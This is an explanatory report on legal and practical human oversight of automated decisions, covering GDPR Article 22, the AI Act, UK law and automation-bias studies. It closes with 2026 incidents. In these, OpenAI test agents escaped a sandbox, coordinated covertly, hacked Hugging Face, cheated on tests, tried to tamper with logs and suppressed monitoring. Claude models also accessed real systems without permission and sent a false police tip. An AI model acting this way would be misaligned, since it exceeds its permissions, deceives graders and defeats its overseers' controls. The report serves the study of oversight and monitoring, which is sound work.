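Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, ranks federal departments' automated systems from level I to level IV. The ranking depends on a system's likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and on how hard those effects are to reverse. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. At the lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. European law instead gives individuals a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

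Departments assess their own systems with a standard questionnaire and must publish the results. The immigration department rated its visa triage at level II, so the directive's rule on human decisions does not apply to it, but the department chose to let only officers refuse applications.

A department running something like Robodebt might also have chosen a low rating, reasoning that it could refund mistaken debts. A higher rating would have put an official's name on each demand, but the official might still have accepted averaged income as proof. The directive also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the design stage. Australian officials consulted theirs in 2014 but left the lawyers' warning out of the proposal they sent to cabinet.

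## European law on human oversight of automated decisions

Canada's directive requires a human decision only for some government systems, while European law also covers private companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or rejecting a job application would usually have such an effect.

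Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the closely related British law, explains that human review plays two roles under these rules. If a person is involved before the decision is made, it may no longer be "solely automated", and Article 22 then does not apply. Review after the decision is a safeguard for the person affected. The first role gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer even if that reviewer does almost nothing.

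Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, used the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a human rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automatic system and the rules for automated decisions no longer apply. One of his examples is border police who search passengers picked out by an algorithm. Officers may ignore its suggestions in theory, but he thought they were very unlikely to do so.

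### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A German authority declined to order disclosure, and she went to court.

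SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The main factual reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's act counted. The lender could not have explained the score to OQ because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision.

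Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This helps people who never learn that software assessed them.

The ruling did not ban credit scores, because the three exceptions to Article 22 still apply. It also left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers is clearly covered, but one that approves 20 of them after a real assessment may not be. A company can no longer avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm the result, and the supplier of a score may be held responsible for it.

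*Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) reports a penalty for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without human review. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated hiring decisions for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns a decision about a person. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of the system, and it applies to high-risk AI even if a human makes every final decision. The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing it must be able to:

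- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* sets out. The developer could therefore comply by providing a working stop button, while the organisation breaks the law by assigning oversight to a junior employee who is not allowed to press it.

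Neither article applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. The main duties were due to start on August 2, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under existing EU safety law. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to give time to prepare technical standards and support for companies.

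### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes the change while the bill was before Parliament. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision. It must instead let the people affected make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the outcome. The general prohibition remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, race or religion.

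The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones objected that individuals would have to enforce their rights, when he thought companies should have to show why automation was permissible. He also warned of weaker safeguards for decisions based on someone's postcode, nationality or sex (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The change probably matters most to people who do not know that software rejected them, since they have no reason to ask for a review. It matters less where a company could already rely on a contract or obtain explicit consent.

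| | GDPR Article 22 | British rules since the 2025 Act | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | The same | High-risk AI systems, including those that only advise |
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, but stricter for sensitive data | Permission if people can oversee the system |
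| Human role | Intervene when the affected person asks | The same | Monitor, interpret, override and stop |
| Main duty falls on | Whoever makes the decision, including some suppliers of scores | Whoever makes the decision | The developer and the organisation using the system |
| Applies from | May 2018 | Early 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Many organisations may not know that these rules apply to them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the regulator found that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise this or know which safeguards they needed.

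In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law, a single regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems. It found that AI developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

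The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Such a test would be harder to pass than one that requires only that a person take part. The government had two months to respond, and the committee's recommendations are not binding.

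### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe it. According to Crick's summary, the policies often assume that people can do tasks that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. The software would be hard to defend on its own, but if a caseworker approves each flag, the agency can tell critics that a human makes the decision. It then gets permission for a system that it should have repaired or abandoned. When a mistake becomes public, the caseworker who approved it looks responsible, although others chose the software and set the workload. In this way, the legal requirement for human oversight helps to make the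 caseworker a moral crumple zone.

Green does not reject human oversight, but he would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then have to open its case to public scrutiny. This would reverse the usual order, in which an organisation adds a reviewer and assumes the reviewer will catch errors.

A weak check is better than none only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce and the reviewer's presence does not lead the organisation to accept a worse system.

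### Do people correct algorithmic errors?

Several studies suggest that wrong advice misleads even experts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes three experiments.

In the first, published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

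In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Some received recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other researchers found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to be right. An explanation can help a reviewer spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing, so developers need to test explanations on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

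The largest and most recent of the three studies, reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, tested fairness in field experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These results raise doubts about a law that relies on employees to protect people outside the company, and they suggest that fixing the algorithm may do more good than adding a reviewer.

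These experiments show how bad advice affects people, but not whether review improves a system overall. That also depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

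*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 20. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors, so the 1,000 reviews reduce the total by one. The reviewer may still be worth having if the corrected errors were much more serious than the new ones, but an organisation would need to measure this.

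The test is harder to pass when the system is more accurate. If the system made 10 errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 50, the same reviewer would fix 4 errors and add about 20 new ones.

How often people agree with a system is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they oversee it. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed it in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong 5% of the time, officers who changed exactly those assessments would have corrected every error, while officers who changed 5% at random would have caught only one error in 20.

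### Time, information, authority and a working override

The EDPS paper derives practical conditions from findings like these. A reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to disagree and a real intention to protect the people affected. The organisation has to provide most of these.

- **Time.** The reviewer needs long enough to assess the case, and the time depends on the task. Confirming that a photo shows a driver is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Wagner cites an estimate that an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. At that pace a guard would see 300 people an hour, with little opportunity to question an algorithm's suggestion.
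- **Information.** The reviewer should know the system's limits, how confident it is and why it reached a result. The EDPS recommends training people on real examples of failure, which research has linked to lower automation bias.
- **Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.
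- **A working override.** The control must be clear and quick enough to use. It also has to stop the right thing, unlike the window in which Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click.

Where time permits, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. This preserves their independence and lets the organisation measure how often the output changes their minds. A second reviewer can also check the case, and the EDPS distinguishes two ways to do this. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first decision, which suits slow administrative work. In a parallel check, neither reviewer sees the other's answer, so one reviewer's mistake is less likely to influence the other.

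Reviewers also lose concentration if the system rarely fails. Airport security staff have a similar problem, so some X-ray machines insert images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then show the operator whether they caught them. An organisation could similarly plant false loan refusals among real ones and measure how many its reviewers detect. The result might overstate how well they catch the system's own errors, since planted ones may be easier to recognise.

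These conditions are expensive to meet, and the EDPS paper is not a legal interpretation. But they would let a regulator test whether oversight is "effective" under Article 14. The regulator could ask for the time spent per case, the number of overrides, what happened to staff who made them, and how many planted errors reviewers missed.

### A formal analysis of three arrangements

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that the law pays too little attention to where the human contributes. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the human is the outside source.

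A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Questions whose answers the software ignores are therefore not real. The option to stop the machine is not a real question either, because stopping produces no result. This definition gives three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Real questions | A route planner as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only stop the process or let it finish | It proposes one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
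| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | It offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver and the software work out the destination, timing and stops together |

The theory does not account for human limits. A planner could in principle replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single list at the end, but the list would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options.

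Baum and Laux consider a person who must approve an action to be in the loop, but Chiodo and colleagues call the same person a trivial monitor if the only choice is yes or no. "Trivial" refers only to the person's effect on the calculation. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode cannot change how the computer classifies a track, but can save an aircraft by declining to fire. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping is a crucial safety role.

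On their reading, Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring for significant decisions about people, and regulators currently treat endpoint action as meaningful oversight. In the SCHUFA case, the lender was supposed to make the final choice but almost always followed the score, so its endpoint action became trivial monitoring in practice. They recommend involved interaction, in which the person can question the relevance of each factor before there is a result to influence them.

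They also claim that this choice involves an unavoidable trade-off. Each real question lets people learn something about what the machine is doing, which makes the result easier to explain. But when the person and the machine have influenced each other many times, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. A single decision at the end makes the human's contribution clear but the process more opaque.

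The difficulty is real, but the mathematics does not prove the trade-off is unavoidable, because the definitions classify types of computation and do not measure explainability or responsibility. If the software is deterministic and has recorded every answer, an investigator can change one answer and rerun the software. This works for a short exchange, but in a long one, a different early answer might have led the person to answer later questions differently, and 20 yes-or-no answers already allow more than a million combinations.

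Legislators and courts can also assign legal responsibility without tracing each cause. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act names a responsible company before any crash. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. Parliament soon changed the law so that a victim could recover the full sum from any one of them. Both rules compensate people despite the uncertainty, but they don't show who deserves blame.

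Clear attribution can also be unfair, because the easily identified person who clicks "approve" at the end may be a moral crumple zone.

### Can these rules work at machine speed?

Much of the automation that acts within seconds falls outside both Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 22 does not apply to a mistaken share order, because the order is not a decision about a person's rights. The AI Act excludes military systems and does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk. The two laws mostly govern lending, recruitment, welfare and similar work, where the number of decisions makes human oversight difficult.

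Review on request can handle large numbers of decisions because the work grows with the number of objections. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a day about a platform's users, and 1% of them lead to a request for a review that takes 15 minutes. The platform would need about 33 reviewers working 7.5 hours a day, compared with more than 3,300 to check every decision.

The saving from automation depends on most people not asking for human review. Some don't ask because they accept a correct decision, but others don't know that software was involved or lack the time to object. A successful objection may also leave the faulty rule in place, as happened with Robodebt. A law based on individual review therefore gives people a remedy but is a poor way to control the system.

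Article 14 answers part of this criticism, because it does not require anyone to approve each output. According to the plain-language summary in INNOQ's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor, intervene, understand and override. A supervisor could watch the rate of loan refusals, notice that it has doubled since a software update and stop the system. This would not help the people already refused, but it would protect later applicants. The involved interaction that Chiodo and colleagues prefer could not work this way, because the system would have to wait for a person's answers in every case.

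Article 26 supports this use because it requires organisations to monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. A lender can also stop its system fairly safely, because staff can hold applications until the software works again, although applicants may lose a house or a job offer while they wait.

Monitoring still has to satisfy the timing condition. Article 14 sets no time limit for a supervisor to learn of a fault or for the stop to work, and the technical standards could usefully require developers to measure both delays. Where harm comes faster than a person can react, an automatic limit has to stop the system first. Such a limit can support human oversight under Article 14 but cannot replace it, because people must be able to oversee the system while it runs.

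In one case the Act does require individual review. If a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in a public place, identifies someone, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule slows the response to the pace of two human reviewers, but the delay is reasonable when the next step is to stop a stranger in the street.

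## AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task. Two people can confirm a facial-recognition match before anyone acts on it, but they could not confirm every action taken by several hundred agents working day and night. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour more than six weeks earlier. Claude models made by Anthropic, another AI developer, also acted on real websites and computer systems without permission that year.

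### From the first note to the break-in

The most detailed account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the activity that followed came from an experimental model for internal research, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

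OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and, in most cases, without internet access. But they could all reach an internal store of software packages. During training in May they began leaving notes for one another there and then found ways to reach the internet through it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store; at about this time, an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
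| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a test whose agents are using the notes; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by the agents brings down the store; responders find that someone has gained administrator access and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by another route and start a new message board |
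| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were looking for answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might hold them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found the answer.

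Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also misused an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

### Fifty-five days to understand

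| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the notes and internet access, about May 26 | The break-in begins, July 11 | 46 days |
| The same | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, July 20 | 55 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue, June 27 | The break-in begins | 14 days |
| Alert on July 19, 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The window for intervention had opened long before that. Staff had about 46 days after the first sign they noticed, but they took 55 to understand it, so OpenAI failed the timing condition by about nine days.

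Acting in May might not have prevented the break-in, because those notes came from training runs, not the July tests. It could still have helped, because the research model was trained while the message board existed and training rewarded some of this behaviour.

June 27 was a better opportunity to intervene. The responders had correctly identified the test and the message board, and on-call staff only had to stop it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Two groups of employees had seen the board by then, but, as with the emails at Knight Capital, the information had not reached the people making the decision.

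On July 5 and 6, staff treated the problem as a security flaw. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known route and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. These repairs were sensible, but the same agents still had the same impossible tasks, and they found a new route about a day after the tests resumed.

The stop on July 19 came six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it limited further damage at OpenAI. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the stop, agents there had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and taken administrator control of a computing cluster. Stopping everything took longer. A kill switch for agents requires a complete list of where they run, and although OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by July 20 and reported all work with that family of models shut down by July 23, six days later it found another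 version still running.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses that no human directed the agents' individual steps. The UN General Assembly established the panel, which has 40 experts. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worries more that training can give agents goals of their own and teach them to hide what they do. The fact that people halted these agents does not prove that they could halt more capable ones.

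### OpenAI's new default

Before the incident, OpenAI used "chain-of-thought monitoring", in which software examines the reasoning a model writes while it works, but it had not run these monitors on the tests involved. By late August, it required them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during an evaluation or training by trial and error. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

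An alert alone might have changed little, since staff had received one on June 27 and let the test run despite being unsure about it. The more important change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Knight's technology team had needed a rule like this in 2012.

This default suits a test because pausing is a good safe state. It wastes computing time, but staff can restart the run later. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It paused some training of its latest models, at what it called significant cost, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

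### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic found its own incidents largely by searching old records. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

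Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a requirement for a token or fee to access data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

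In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent those two months following it up, with no way of knowing that a machine had invented it.

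No one at either company intervened in time, though the delays are not directly comparable and the harm was very different. OpenAI's staff saw a warning but did not understand it, while Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip and tell the police. The recipient's spam filter was the first safeguard to stop the tip.

In response to the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had announced better containment and monitoring and new practices for outside testers. It attributed the earlier incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

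### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

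The state argues that this conduct violates California's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance. It wants the court to order an end to the practices, make the defendants surrender any resulting profits, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so an order to end the practices would probably matter more to OpenAI. A court could count the violations quite differently, and the state has yet to prove its allegations.

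The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how the company learned of the intrusion. The complaint refers to a claim by OpenAI that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report describes an internal alert on July 19, after which staff found stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, the intrusion was over by the time OpenAI found out.

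OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's cases show that other companies do have the same problem, but this does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

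Some critics object to calling the agents "rogue". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an investigation focused on the models' behaviour could give the company a defence. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) accuses the UN panel of sidelining corporate liability.

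Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, but people at OpenAI reduced the safeguards, gave agents a shared store, left the monitors off and resumed the tests on July 7. The case is a weak example of a responsibility gap because people can be held responsible for those decisions. The panel's concern is compatible with this view, since a company can be at fault for running agents whose behaviour it does not fully understand.

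It is harder to establish which people at OpenAI should be held responsible. The company's report identifies staff only by role, and the lawsuit names two organisations. The on-call staff who let the test continue could become moral crumple zones if they alone were blamed. They made a poor decision, but OpenAI had no clear rule for agents that cooperated without permission, and it had not passed on what another team saw in May.

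### Why people cannot approve every action

Requiring a person to approve every action would have stopped these agents only if that person had recognised the danger. The number of requests makes this unlikely. California puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at about 700. If each agent had asked for permission twice a minute and a reviewer needed 15 seconds per request, answering the 1,400 requests a minute would have taken 350 reviewers on every shift.

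The reviewers would also see very few requests worth refusing. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who handled 240 an hour would see one about every four hours. After a long run of harmless requests, reviewers tend to stop reading them, which is known as "approval fatigue". Citigroup's traders had the same habit with their warning window. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but nearly every request each of them saw would still be harmless.

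Many dangerous actions also look harmless when viewed one at a time. The first message on OpenAI's board only asked whether anyone had a missing file. Reading a public web page or saving a note would not have alarmed most reviewers either. To recognize the danger, they would have needed to see the pattern across agents.

The agents had their own approval system. One of them recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Approval is a safeguard only if the system checks that the approver has the authority to give it.

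### An envelope for isolating a computer

The alternative is to approve a set of actions in advance. Suppose an agent that protects a company's computers from intruders detects a laptop sending large files to an unknown address at 2:14 a.m. An analyst woken by the agent would need 15 minutes to log in and decide what to do, and the laptop would keep sending files in the meantime. If the agent already has approval to disconnect the laptop from the network, it can do so immediately, before most of the data is sent, and the analyst can reconnect the laptop later if the alarm was false.

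The head of security might authorise this action envelope:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read security logs | Allowed |
| Isolate an office laptop | Allowed, up to five an hour; the agent tells the on-call analyst at once |
| Isolate a sixth laptop within the hour | Must wait for the analyst |
| Isolate the payment server | Must wait for the analyst and the head of payments |
| Erase a computer | Must wait for the head of security |
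| Change its own permissions or logs | Blocked |

A simple comparison shows where to draw the line. Let *p* be the probability that the computer is really compromised, *H* the harm from waiting for a person if it is, and *C* the cost of isolating it needlessly if it is not. Acting without approval is better on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose waiting for a person during a real attack would cost $20,000 in stolen data. If needlessly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, the agent should act whenever *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above about 1%. If needlessly isolating the payment server costs $50,000, the agent should act alone only when *p* is above about 71%. Few overnight alerts are that certain, so it makes sense to require a person's approval before isolating the server.

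Reversibility keeps *C* small, which is why the envelope allows isolation but not erasure. But a reversible action can still do harm while it lasts. An isolated laptop in a hospital ward might have been showing a patient's readings, and reconnecting it an hour later would not undo the harm.

Reversible actions can also cause harm when there are many of them. A faulty detector might isolate 3,000 laptops in a minute and close the company for a day, even though staff could easily reconnect each one. The limit of five an hour prevents this. The basket limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked would have worked the same way.

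The company must decide what happens if the analyst never responds. Here the laptop should stay isolated, because otherwise the intruder would get back in while the analyst slept. If isolating a machine could endanger someone, reconnecting it by default may be safer.

For each action, the log should record what the agent observed, which permission it used, when it acted, what changed and how to reverse it. The agent must not be able to edit this record. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their output or message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. However, the company found that they had not altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received.

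The head of security is the decision owner for the envelope. If the agent needlessly isolates three laptops, she must explain why she allowed it to, and the analyst must answer for releasing them promptly. If the agent breaks out of the envelope, whoever built and tested the barrier is also responsible.

OpenAI had set a limit of sorts by denying many of its agents permission to use the internet, but this failed because they could reach it through another service. A written instruction would have been even weaker. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then weighed that against its goal. Other agents refused to take part, but a company cannot rely on each agent's judgement to enforce its limits. The limits have to be hard blocks outside the agent's control, with monitoring in case they fail.

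### Can one AI system watch another?

Only software can read everything that agents do. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken about 430 people a full year.

The search found the same four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If people had instead read a random 1% of all the transcripts, nearly 5 million, they would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the four.

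Claude was checking Claude, and a model that does not regard an action as a violation while performing it may not regard it as one when reviewing it. Ghanem's covariance term describes this kind of shared error. The search found four known incidents, which shows that it can catch similar cases but is weaker evidence that it can catch unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's first stage is less prone to this problem because it searches for web addresses, which does not require a model's judgement. However, it can miss transcripts for other reasons, and those never reach the second stage.

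OpenAI's favourable results need similar caution. It found that its monitors would have caught the behaviour in this incident, but its staff had improved the monitors' ability to recognise that behaviour after learning what had happened, so the test was partly on a case the monitors had been prepared for. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI announced in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

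Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on models writing down what they intend. OpenAI's agents were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the grading software, but monitoring would be much less useful if later models learned to leave such thoughts out. The UN panel considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

Automated monitoring is still useful, because without it nobody would read most transcripts. But a company should measure how much its monitors miss. It could plant unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, use a monitor from another developer, and have people read some of the transcripts that the software cleared. Anthropic has taken a step towards outside checking by planning an independent review with METR, an AI evaluation group that also examined OpenAI's incident with Redwood Research.

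OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Suppose three controls each fail against one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in one attack in 1,000, but if the same weakness defeats all three, they could fail together in one attack in ten. OpenAI's agents found such a weakness on July 19. The 956 secrets they read included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm that day.

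## Two 2026 proposals for named decision-makers and revocable authority

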